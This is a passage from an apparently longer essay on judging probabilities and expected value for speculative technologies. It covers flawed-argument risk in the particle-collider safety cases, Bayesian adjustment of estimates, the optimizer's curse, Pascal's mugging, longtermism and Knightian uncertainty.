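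These rates are only a rough guide. Physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, and many mistakes hardly affect the result. A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results, but most were slips in rounding or copying. In the formula, a flaw counts only if it makes the model's probability unusable. Models of future technologies probably have such flaws much more often than published physics papers do. The first AI 2027 model had disputed equations and a bug in its code, so for a model like that, a 40 percent chance of a serious flaw is more realistic than one in a thousand.

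### The particle-collider case

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to two machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. An influential 1999 analysis concluded that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

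That analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the reported risk.

The safety argument did have a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would observe the Earth's survival even if such disasters were common. After correcting for this, they found a risk below one in a trillion a year. This upper limit was lower than the original argument's, which shows that a flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion.

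With the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, the main fear was of tiny black holes. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, but two of them had also proposed using colliders to test whether black holes evaporate, so critics asked why anyone should assume the answer. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano replied with three arguments, each of which would matter only if the previous one failed:

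1. Several different theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate quickly.
2. Those that did not evaporate would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth is still here.
3. Stable black holes without a charge would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

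Extra arguments, like alternative designs for a machine, help most when they do not share a weakness. If three arguments each had an independent 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. A 0.1 percent chance of a mistake that undermined all three would raise that to at least one in a thousand.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano said in a talk that the probability of disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the whole case for safety fails, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it does. The probability of disaster is then 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times Mangano's limit. The paper also quotes the physicist Lisa Randall, who wrote in another context that a prediction of low risk is "meaningless" if its assumptions are much more uncertain. That goes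 too far here, because Mangano's arguments were still good reasons to think the risk was small, even though they couldn't justify a figure of 10⁻⁴⁰.

Ord and colleagues asked what chance of disaster would be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so if society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, the probability had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If there was a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety case was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 percent. They chose these numbers only as an illustration, but thought it would be overly bold to assume that the chance given a flaw was that low without a substantial argument.

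Such an argument might begin with the fact that the collider could make black holes only if certain speculative theories were true. A mistake in the physics might therefore remove the danger as well as the reason for thinking the collider harmless. The collider's years of running without a disaster are very weak evidence about which estimate was right, because even if the risk had been 0.15 percent, a disaster would almost certainly not have happened.

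Some people objected that the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They also applied the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and people should take a report's one in a billion at face value, and a 10 percent chance that they are right and the figure should be one in a million. The estimate is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 10 million, which is still 100 times the report's figure.

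### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, distinguishes the internal level of confidence, which is the probability a model produces, from the external level, which is what a person should believe after allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a greater than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Such a model would be wrong more than once in a billion times, because a political scientist gets confused, a programmer writes a disastrous bug, or someone publishes the results with the candidates swapped. A person who knows nothing else about the election should therefore put the incumbent's chance of winning much lower than the model's figure.

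The size of the change depends on the fallback, the probability used if the model is wrong. Alexander uses 50 percent, but notes that incumbents in the US Congress win about 90 percent of the time. If the model has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the incumbent's chance of losing is about 0.5 percent with a 50 percent fallback and 0.1 percent with a 90 percent fallback.

A lottery is an exception because the best estimate if the model is wrong is the same as the model's answer. Someone who estimates Bob's chance of winning at one in a billion may have misunderstood the rules, or someone may have rigged the draw, but there is no more reason to think either problem favours Bob than anyone else. The estimate therefore stays at one in a billion.

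Alexander's post followed an online discussion in which one person used the cosmic-ray argument to put the risk from the Large Hadron Collider at one in 10²⁵. Alexander replied that someone who is only 99 percent sure of an argument can use it to reduce a probability by a factor of 100 at most. A person who started at one in a million, and would return to that figure if the argument failed, could go no lower than one in 100 million.

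Alexander's most extreme example is a creationist's calculation that the odds were 10^4,478,296 to 1 in favour of God having made the living cell. Alexander thought the arithmetic was probably right, but it gave the chance of a cell's parts coming together at random. Evolution doesn't work that way, so the calculation couldn't show whether a cell could arise without God.

### Where does the fallback come from?

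Ord and colleagues acknowledged that people have very little idea what the chance of disaster would be if the collider's safety case were flawed. The table shows how much this matters in the two examples at the start of the section.

| Fallback probability | Model's answer is one in a billion, with a 0.1% chance of a flaw | Model's answer is 90%, with a 40% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 in 500 million | 54% |
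| 0.1% | 1 in a million | 54% |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 56% |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 74% |

When the model's answer is tiny, the total is almost proportional to the fallback, so a forecaster who cannot estimate the fallback has little idea of the total. A rough estimate of the fallback is often good enough when the model's answer is moderate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to assess risks in public debate, points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. It also argues that risk managers commonly have to rely on experts' imprecise and contested judgements, and have no alternative when they must make a choice.

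If the model is wrong, a forecaster can fall back on what they believed before seeing it, such as a base rate, as long as finding the flaw would reveal nothing else about the event. But it often would. For example, advanced AI will probably arrive sooner than a model predicts if the model is wrong because it leaves out AI's help with research, and later if it is wrong because it leaves out shortages of chips and electricity. A forecaster should ask in which ways the model is most likely to fail, and what would probably happen in each case.

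Using a causal model for the first term and a base rate for the fallback combines an inside view with an outside view. Hanson and Yudkowsky would still have disagreed about how much weight to give each.

### The hawkmoth effect

The formula treats a model as either sound or flawed, but nearly every model is slightly wrong. In *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argued that, contrary to a common assumption, a nearly correct model can give badly wrong probabilities if it is nonlinear (its outputs do not change in proportion to its inputs).

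The better-known butterfly effect is that, in a chaotic system, a tiny error in today's measurements can ruin a forecast of exactly what will happen. Forecasters can cope by running the model from many slightly different starting points and reporting how often each outcome occurs. But if the model's equations are slightly wrong, these probabilities can be wrong too, which is called the hawkmoth effect.

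Frigg and colleagues used the example of fish in a pond. Let *r* be the number of fish as a share of the most that the pond can hold. A forecaster predicts the next week's value with the equation

4*r*(1 − *r*)

but the true value is

0.9 × 4*r*(1 − *r*) + 0.1 × (16/5) × *r*(1 − 2*r*² + *r*³)

After one week, the two equations never differ by more than 0.005. But errors in the forecaster's equation double each week on average, and seven doublings turn 0.005 into 0.64, which is most of the range from 0 to 1.

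The researchers ran both equations from the same 1,024 starting points. The two sets of probabilities were similar after two and four weeks but hardly overlapped after eight. By then, the true equation still gave useful probabilities, while the forecaster's equation assigned high probabilities to things that did not happen. The researchers repeated the test with 2,048 randomly chosen starting distributions. At eight weeks, the probabilities agreed in only about a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were about as far apart as in the first example.

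Small errors in the probabilities can also be expensive. In a second simulation, the forecaster opened a casino and set odds from his four-week probabilities, which looked nearly right. The gamblers knew no more than he did and followed simple rules, such as betting a tenth of their money on every outcome he gave a probability between 1/16 and 1/8. The casino started with £1 million and went bankrupt within a few rounds in most of the 2,048 runs. It never lasted more than 40 rounds.

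The philosopher Eric Winsberg and his co-authors have disputed the wider significance of these results. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017) accepts that small errors in a model's structure sometimes ruin a forecast faster than ordinary chaos does, but questions how common this is and argues that the fish example is not typical. Frigg and colleagues had also appealed to theorems about structural stability, which roughly means that a small change to a system's equations changes its behaviour only slightly. Winsberg and his co-authors replied that a system can fail to meet the mathematical definition without producing large forecast errors, so people have to judge each model separately.

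Frigg and Smith (2022) reject these criticisms in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, arguing that if a model is structurally unstable, structural errors limit its ability to produce probabilities fit for making decisions. But the 2014 paper had already conceded that there was no rigorous proof that probability forecasts generally go wrong in this way. In the fish example, the two sets of probabilities became similar again after 16 and 32 weeks, though Frigg and colleagues warned that this would not happen in every system. The example proves that a small structural error can ruin a probability forecast, but Winsberg is right that it doesn't show how often this happens.

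Frigg and colleagues want modellers to show that their models are stable before using them for prediction. One partial test is to change the equations slightly and see whether the answer changes much. titotal's comparison of six growth curves for AI time horizons was a similar test. The wide range of dates they gave shows that the forecast depended on the choice of equation. It does not demonstrate a hawkmoth effect, because the curves differed far more than the two fish equations. In *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, Thompson and Smith recommend that climate modellers state explicit judgements about how their models relate to the real climate. A technology forecaster who writes down a value for P(sound) does much the same.

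### Averaging models and combining them

A forecaster with several plausible models can use all of them. In Bayesian model averaging, each model starts with a prior probability of being true. The forecaster multiplies this by the probability that the model gave to the data that people later observed, and scales the results so that they add up to 1. These become the weights in

P(event) = sum of (weight of each model × that model's probability for the event)

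The weights add up to 1 because the method assumes that exactly one model on the list is true. The data gradually identify that model, and the forecaster needs the average only until then. If every model on the list is false, the weight still tends to move to a single model, and the forecaster becomes confident in a false model.

Suppose projects of a certain type succeed half the time. One model gives each project a 30 percent chance of success, another gives it 70 percent, and the forecaster starts with equal trust in both. After 52 successes and 48 failures, the second model is (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁴, or about 30, times as likely as the first. It gets 97 percent of the weight, and the averaged forecast is 69 percent. With 48 successes and 52 failures, the forecast would be 31 percent. Changing the outcomes of four projects out of 100 moves the forecast by 38 points, and both forecasts are about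 19 points from the true rate.

Combining models means treating the mixture as a new model and choosing the weights that make the *mixture* best fit the record. With 52 successes in 100, the best mixture puts 55 percent of the weight on the second model and 45 percent on the first, and forecasts 52 percent. This method doesn't require either model to be true. But if the second model were true, an equal mixture with fixed weights would keep predicting 50 percent, while Bayesian averaging would soon settle close to the correct 70 percent.

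Ord and colleagues' formula averages two entries, the model and everything else. The second entry ensures that the truth is included, but it makes no predictions, so the forecaster has to supply the fallback. Adding more versions of the same model does not solve this problem. In the fish example, changing the number 4 in the forecaster's equation would never produce the true equation, so an average over many such versions would still leave it out.

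Choosing weights from a record also requires a long list of past forecasts with known outcomes. The 2022 forecasting tournament provided a short one. No such list exists for brain emulation or molecular manufacturing, so a forecaster has to choose the weights by judgement, as Muehlhauser and Davidson did with reference classes. Combining models also cannot remove an error they all share, such as a mistake in the forecast of computing and research that all three of the AI Futures Project's methods use.

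## How should uncertainty change an expected-value estimate?

Even a very small probability can decide what someone should do if the possible benefit is large enough. In an invented example, a funder can spend $1 million on a well-tested health programme that will save 300 lives, or on research with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a technology that saves a billion. The research has the higher expected value, at 1,000 lives. If a critic cuts its chance of success to one in 10 million, the expected value falls to 100 lives. But a supporter can reply that the technology might save 100 billion people over the centuries, which raises the figure to 10,000. If supporters can keep raising their estimate of the benefit, no tested programme can match the research's expected value.

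Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, often heard that charities trying to prevent human extinction must be the best ones to support because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. In his reply, GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he accepted that donors should try to do the most expected good. But he objected to treating a rough estimate as the expected value, even if the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

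He compared a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. The website BeerAdvocate handles this problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, which was 3.66 at the time. Under that rule, three five-star reviews give a score of (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13, or 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

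Charities have no count of reviews, so Karnofsky used the size of the likely error instead. If the prior and the error both follow bell curves, then

adjusted value = prior + weight × (estimate − prior)

weight = (prior spread)² ÷ ((prior spread)² + (typical error)²)

The spread and the typical error are standard deviations. The first line has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's correction for intuitive forecasts. Suppose that projects are worth 1 unit on average, with a spread of 1. If someone estimates that a speculative project is worth 1,000, with a typical error of 1,000, the weight is about one in a million and the adjusted value is 1.001. An estimate of 10 with an error of 2 gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2, and an adjusted value of 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8, so the project with the smaller estimate has the higher adjusted value.

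If a donor cut the larger estimate to 1 percent of its value as a precaution, it would still be 10, which is more than 2.8. Karnofsky opposed such flat discounts because they don't adjust for how rough the estimate is or how far it is from the prior. He objected for the same reason to Ord and colleagues' method of allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting estimates towards a prior, but that the right prior in extreme cases is not a bell curve.

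### What the adjustment assumes

The speculative project's result depends on its error being as large as the estimate. With an error of 10 instead of 1,000, the adjusted value would be 10.9, and the speculative project would be the better choice. A large error is reasonable for an estimate made by multiplying several guesses. But assuming a large error because the estimate sounds too good to be true counts the same suspicion twice, since the prior already makes high values unlikely.

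*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas, 2013) describes a related form of double counting. If the people who made an estimate had already lowered it because such projects usually disappoint, a donor who adjusts it again applies the same prior twice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, funded the paper, which was written as a reply.

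Kaas's main objection is that a bell curve has very thin tails. A value ten standard deviations above the average is about 10²² times less likely than the average, so hardly any evidence could make it believable. Real projects vary more than a bell curve implies. Carl Shulman, whom Kaas quotes, pointed out that vaccinations in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charities in rich countries. Under a bell curve, the chance of a charity being seven standard deviations above the average is less than one in 100 billion. Karnofsky thought his argument would also work if the *logarithm* of a project's value followed a bell curve. Kaas replied that the argument would then be weaker, because rare high values pull the expected value above the median.

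The table compares the bell-shaped prior with a Cauchy distribution, which has a similar hump in the middle but much heavier tails. Both are centred on 1, and the Cauchy prior puts half its probability between 0 and 2.

| Estimate | Typical error | Adjusted value, bell-shaped prior | Adjusted value, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2.8 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.1 | 980 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 | 1.95 |
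| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.000001 | 1.95 |

With the Cauchy prior, a fairly precise estimate of 1,000 shrinks very little and ranks well above the estimate of 10. The wild guesses still rank below both. Karnofsky's argument against wild guesses therefore also works with fatter tails than he used, but his formula can discount a surprising, well-supported claim far too much.

The last two rows are equal because, in a Cauchy distribution, the chance of a value above X falls in proportion to 1/X. If it fell more slowly, larger claims would be worth more, however rough they were. Karnofsky agreed that the crucial question was whether the prior probability falls faster than the claimed impact rises. He expected any prior that did not fall that fast to have strange and problematic implications.

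Baseball results can test these adjustments because the players' later performance is known. In 1970, Roberto Clemente had hits in 40 percent of his first 45 attempts, while the average for a group of 18 players was 26.5 percent. The standard adjustment moved every player's estimate towards the average by the same proportion and predicted 29 percent for Clemente, who went on to hit 34.6 percent. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Pérez, 2011) found that heavy-tailed priors moved the exceptional players' estimates less and reduced the overall prediction error by up to 7 percent. The choice of prior can matter more than this: in simulations in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), adjusting with a bell-shaped prior was worse than not adjusting at all when the true effects had very heavy tails.

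The statisticians could estimate the prior from the other players' records, but a donor has to choose one, and that choice can determine the conclusion. David Barry, a reader of Karnofsky's post, started with a published estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5 percent. A typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95 percent of charities span a 10,000-fold range in cost-effectiveness, but for $260 if they span only a tenfold range.

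Karnofsky preferred to rely on an intuitive prior drawn from experience, though he admitted that this could become an excuse for believing what one wants. Kaas doubted that experience of everyday actions is much use in judging the rare ones that might affect the whole world. Few people have seen the results of such an action, which is a good reason to distrust a confident prior in either direction.

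### The optimizer's curse

A donor who compares many projects and picks the one with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Estimates that are too high are more likely to come out on top, so the highest one tends to contain a large upward error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and proposed correcting it with Bayesian adjustment, which they called "disciplined skepticism".

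Suppose every option is worth nothing and each estimate has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then tends to rise with the number of options.

| Number of worthless options | Average estimate for the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of their simulated figures. They still found that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, because a clearly better option doesn't need an error in its favor to be chosen.

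If all the estimates are equally reliable and share a prior, adjusting them for uncertainty lowers the expected benefit but doesn't change their order. When some are much less reliable than others, the optimizer's curse also leads people to choose the wrong option. Suppose a tested project is known to be worth 1, and a speculative one is worth 0 but its estimate has a typical error of 10. The speculative project will look better 46 percent of the time, and in those cases its estimated value will average 8.6. A funder who surveys many far-future technologies should therefore expect the highest estimate to be among the least reliable.

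### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky called an extreme version of the puzzle "Pascal's mugging." A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. The threat is almost certainly empty. But if a person holds the probability fixed while the stranger raises the number of victims, the expected harm eventually outweighs the five dollars.

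Karnofsky's formula avoids this. With a prior of 0 and a spread of 1, a claim of X with an error of X has an adjusted value of

X ÷ (X² + 1)

This is 0.099 when X is 10 and 0.001 when X is 1,000, so a larger threat deserves less attention. By contrast, someone who gives the stranger a fixed 0.01 percent chance of telling the truth gets 0.0001 × X, which grows without limit. But the bell-shaped error in the first formula fits this case badly. It makes half of X more likely to be the true figure than X itself, when the stranger is either lying or telling the truth. The estimate should depend on how much less likely the threat becomes as X grows.

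Some priors don't make huge numbers unlikely enough. One popular prior gives more probability to hypotheses that take fewer words or lines of code to describe. A short formula can describe a number too large to write out, so under this prior the size of a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks.

Hanson suggested a reason why the probability should fall as fast as the stakes grow. Only a few people can decide the fate of a vast number of others, so anyone should think it very unlikely that they are in that position, and less likely the more people would be affected. Another solution is to cap how much any outcome can matter, which changes the person's values instead of the probabilities.

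Kaas thought that a probability has to come from a view of how the world works and shouldn't be chosen just because it leads to a sensible decision. He imagined a coin that would always land heads if an extraordinary claim were true and would otherwise be fair. About 73 heads in a row would overcome odds of 10²² to 1 against the claim. If no possible run of heads would persuade someone, that person has effectively ruled the claim out in advance.

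A low chance of success does not always make a bet a Pascal's mugging. In Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Alexander answered a journalist who had attacked AI-safety charities for multiplying tiny probabilities by 10⁵⁴ future people. He agreed that this argument was shaky, but said that people worried about AI rarely used it and did not need it. Kaas similarly argued, about MIRI, that one donation is unlikely to decide whether advanced AI turns out safe, just as it is unlikely to decide an election, but that the outcome itself can still be fairly likely.

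Kaas also cited an estimate by Anna Salamon that a dollar of research on AI risk would save eight existing lives. A health charity that spends $1,000 per life saves 0.001 lives with the same dollar, so the research would be better if Salamon's estimate had more than a one-in-8,000 chance of being right. That probability is small, but far larger than the one in the mugger's case. Still, Salamon's figure is the kind of rough estimate that Karnofsky wanted people to adjust, and the comparison assumes that the research does no harm if the estimate is wrong. Kaas accepted that Karnofsky had claimed to rule out only those charities of this kind whose case rested on "if there's even a chance".

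### Sequence and cluster thinking

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky extended his criticism from single estimates to ways of reasoning. Sequence thinking means building one model, making a best guess at each step and accepting whatever follows. Karnofsky gave Hanson's argument for cryonics as an excellent example. Cluster thinking means looking at a question from several perspectives, drawing a conclusion from each, and weighing the conclusions by how reliable the perspectives seem.

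Karnofsky's example is a choice between vaccinating children against rotavirus and funding basic research that might help people to colonise space. Suppose that, according to a calculation with invented figures, the research is a million times as valuable as the vaccines, but the calculation has only a one-in-1,000 chance of being sound. If the research is worthless when the calculation is wrong, a sequence thinker still values it at 1,000 times as much as the vaccines. A cluster thinker might also consider that plans like this have usually failed, that most experts are unimpressed and that nobody will know soon whether the money helped. They would then treat the calculation as one weak argument for the research and choose the vaccines.

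This protects people from a mistake in a single step, but it also limits how much a correct calculation can change their minds. A calculation that makes the research a million times as valuable would carry about as much weight as one that makes it ten times as valuable. Jonah S. raised this problem before the 2014 post, in a comment on Karnofsky's 2011 post. He thought that the best projects may be many orders of magnitude better than the rest, and that intuition is poor at noticing such differences.

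A sequence thinker can also answer that past failures and expert opinion belong in the model, where other people can check how much weight they get. That is right in principle. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's 2011 post and later co-founded Anthropic, replied that people could in principle explain the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth, but would do better to think about economics and psychology. He also thought that writing numbers down tempts people to forget their doubts about them.

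The weights a cluster thinker gives to different perspectives are hard to check, and perspectives that rest on the same prejudice can together outweigh a good argument. Cluster thinking is more useful for deciding whether to trust a surprising calculation than for estimating how large a benefit might be. If the perspectives point to very different conclusions, the donor has a reason to look for the step in the calculation that the other perspectives give reason to doubt.

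### How long will the effect last?

Even a successful attempt to improve the far future may not have a lasting effect. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled this problem to test longtermism, the view that what people should do depends mainly on how their actions affect the far future. Tarsney compared two ways to spend $1 million. Vitamin A supplements would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would slightly raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years.

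The benefit of the research ends when some later event would have made the world the same either way. A different catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved, or a new civilisation might arise where the first had died out. If such an event has a constant yearly probability *r*, and civilisation stays on Earth with the same value each year, then

expected benefit = increase in chance of survival × value per year ÷ *r*

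Tarsney deliberately chose assumptions unfavourable to longtermism. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of the work that humanity will do in a thousand years, and he assumed that it raises the chance of survival by a hundredth of that, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If each year of survival is worth about 6 billion healthy years, the research matches the supplements when *r* is 0.000000012, since 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ ÷ 0.000000012 = 10,000 healthy years.

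In Tarsney's other model, civilisation spreads to the stars, so its value grows roughly with the cube of time. Halving *r* then multiplies the value of that growth by 16 instead of 2. The table gives thresholds from Thornley's summary of the paper, with the corresponding average wait for a nullifying event (1 ÷ *r*).

| Assumption about civilisation | The research wins if *r* is below | Average wait at the threshold |
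|---|---|---|
| It spreads to the stars | 0.000135 | 7,400 years |
| It stays on Earth | 0.000000012 | 83 million years |
| It stays on Earth, with more generous assumptions | 0.006 | 170 years |

In the last row, the research cuts the risk by one in 10 billion, and the future civilisation is worth 100 times as much each year as today's. Tarsney also cites Todd's 2017 estimate that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which implies a reduction of one in 10 million for each million dollars. Using that figure in the first Earth-bound calculation raises the threshold to 0.06 a year. Tarsney warns against taking any of these numbers too seriously. The answer depends at least as much on what a million dollars can achieve now as on how long the effect lasts, and nobody has measured either.

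Uncertainty about *r* raises the expected value of the long shot. If *r* is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.00000001, the benefit's expected duration is the average of 100 years and 100 million years, or about 50 million years, nearly all of it from the possibility that *r* is tiny. Using the average value of *r*, about 0.005, would give a duration of only 200 years.

Thornley gives a more extreme case. Suppose a person sees a one-in-1,000 chance that civilisation will spread to the stars. Assuming it does, they see a one-in-1,000 chance that *r* is at most one in a million, and a one-in-a-million chance that each star supports at least 10²⁵ lives. The research is then more than 100 billion times as valuable as the supplements. If the last two possibilities are independent, this result depends on the chance that all three hold, which is about one in a trillion.

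Tarsney's model limits how long influence lasts, but it doesn't determine whether anyone should act on such a small chance. It also doesn't adjust the final figure towards a prior, which Karnofsky would do. Someone who finds a factor of 100 billion hard to believe can treat it as evidence that one of the small probabilities was too high. Tarsney concluded that the case for longtermism may require either further facts about the world or a willingness to gamble on minuscule probabilities.

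### When to investigate and when to wait

Uncertainty makes research more valuable when the result could change a decision. Consider Jones's imaginary $50 million proposal for molecular nanotechnology, which he would have replaced with a $2 million study. Suppose, with invented figures, that the full programme has a 10 percent chance of producing benefits worth $400 million and otherwise produces nothing. Its expected benefit is $40 million, so a funder should reject it. If the study could show for certain whether the programme would work, the funder would pay for the programme only in the good case. The study's net value would be

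0.1 × ($400 million − $50 million) − $2 million = $33 million

The study is worth buying only because the programme's benefit is uncertain. If the programme were certain to produce $40 million, the expected benefit would be the same, but the funder would reject the programme whatever the study found.

A weak study can also waste money. Suppose its result is positive for 90 percent of programmes that would work and 80 percent of those that would not. A positive result then raises the chance of success only from 10 to 11 percent, and the funder should still not fund the full programme. If the result is positive for only 20 percent of programmes that would fail, a positive result raises the chance to 33 percent. The full programme then becomes worth funding, and the study has a net value of about $20 million.

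In a follow-up post, GiveWell used its formula to show why it helps to examine a charity from several angles. In the earlier example, an estimate of 10 with an error of 2 had an adjusted value of 2.8. Four independent estimates of 10 would halve the error and raise the adjusted value to 5.5. If all four relied on the same doubtful assumption, the adjusted value would stay close to 2.8, so a funder should pay for a study that tests the assumption rather than a fifth calculation that relies on it.

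Waiting can have the same benefit as a study if someone else's work will provide the answer. Suppose the nanotechnology programme has a 20 percent chance of success, so starting it today is worth $30 million. If the funder will later learn for certain whether it would work, the option to start then is worth 20 percent of the $350 million net gain from success, or $70 million, before subtracting any value lost to delay. The funder should wait if at least 43 percent of that $70 million would remain after the delay.

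The chance to act may disappear, however. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that it will be too late to start, waiting five years leaves an expected value of $41 million, which still beats starting now, but waiting ten years leaves $24 million, which does not. Waiting to prepare for a technology with a very uncertain arrival date carries the same risk, because the technology may arrive while people are still waiting to learn more. Nobody learns anything by waiting if every funder leaves the research to the others, and no study in the next few decades will measure how often civilisations fail over millions of years.

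## When is it better to give no probability?

Calculating an expected benefit requires a probability. For a technology that may be decades away, that probability is often a guess, and some economists and philosophers think people should sometimes refuse to give one.

In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes independently distinguished risk, which people can measure from how often something has happened, from uncertainty, which they can't measure (Dupuy and Grinbaum 2005, *Living with Uncertainty*). Knight's example of a risk was bursting champagne bottles. A producer can't tell which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Keynes gave examples of uncertainty in a 1937 article, including the chance of a European war and how soon a new invention would become obsolete. "We simply do not know," he wrote. Economists now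 call this Knightian uncertainty.

Most decision theorists dropped the distinction after the 1950s, when the statistician Leonard Savage based probability on choices. Suppose someone would rather get a prize if a nanofactory exists by 2050 than have a one-in-ten chance of winning the same prize in a lottery. On Savage's approach, that person gives the nanofactory more than a 10 percent chance. Savage showed that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they had a probability for every event.

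Dupuy and Grinbaum thought that this approach did not suit nanotechnology because every great discovery or catastrophe is a singular event, with no frequency to measure. They also noted that research can increase uncertainty by revealing unsuspected complications. These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but people can still compare singular events. A nanofactory is clearly less likely by next year than by 2100, and Keynes himself thought that people could sometimes rank probabilities they couldn't measure.

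### Popper on future knowledge

Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of human history. He reasoned that history depends heavily on what people come to know, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because anyone who could would know it already. Masrani uses this argument against longtermism in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. He also quotes Popper's limits on the argument, which allows predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions and rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it.

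A forecaster can estimate the chance of a discovery without knowing exactly what will be discovered. A chemist can give a 30 percent chance that someone will find a room-temperature superconductor by 2040 without claiming to know its formula. Planners often need only that estimate. A power company deciding whether to build ordinary cables would like to know how likely such a material is, whatever it is made of.

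Popper's argument doesn't rule out every probability about the content of a discovery either. Someone who gives heads a 50 percent chance before a coin toss is assigning a probability to what people will soon learn. But that figure comes from the coin's symmetry, and forecasters have nothing similar from which to estimate how hard it will be to invent a missing idea. The argument therefore rules out describing a discovery in advance and gives a reason to doubt the odds of making one, but it doesn't make those odds meaningless.

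Max Daniel, a researcher whose objections Masrani discusses, compared long-range AI forecasts with climate forecasts. The climate in 2100 depends on batteries, reactors and policies that nobody can describe yet, but governments still plan for it. Masrani answers that climate science relies on physical laws, which always hold, while AI forecasts rely on trends, which can stop. The difference is real but smaller than he suggests, because a forecaster can use physics to calculate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide would cause, but not how much people will emit. Masrani also gave "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. That judgement looks far too confident now that AI has solved a Millennium problem.

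His complaint about enormous numbers is stronger. A paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill lists six possible futures and estimates the number of lives in each by multiplying its length by the number of lives per century. The smallest, in which people stay on Earth for about as long as a typical mammal species, contains 10¹⁴ lives. The largest, in which digital minds fill the Milky Way, contains 10⁴⁵. If the largest had a one-in-a-billion chance, it would still add 10³⁶ lives to the expected total, or 10²² times as many as the smallest future contains. The total therefore depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody has a good way to estimate.

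Forecasts can also change what they predict, which Popper called the Oedipus effect. Sarma and colleagues give Moore's Law as an example. Chip makers used it as a shared plan, and Gordon Moore said it became more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. A published date for advanced AI might similarly attract money that makes the technology arrive sooner, or persuade governments to delay it.

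### Speculative ethics

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to a common kind of argument about imagined technologies. It begins with an "if" that presents a merely possible invention, and continues with a "then" that treats the consequences as problems that need attention now. For example, if medicine could one day stop ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to killing. This is a fair conditional question, but someone may go on to accuse people who doubt the technology of causing deaths, as if the treatment were already on its way. Nordmann thought people have a limited supply of ethical concern and should not use it on incredible futures.

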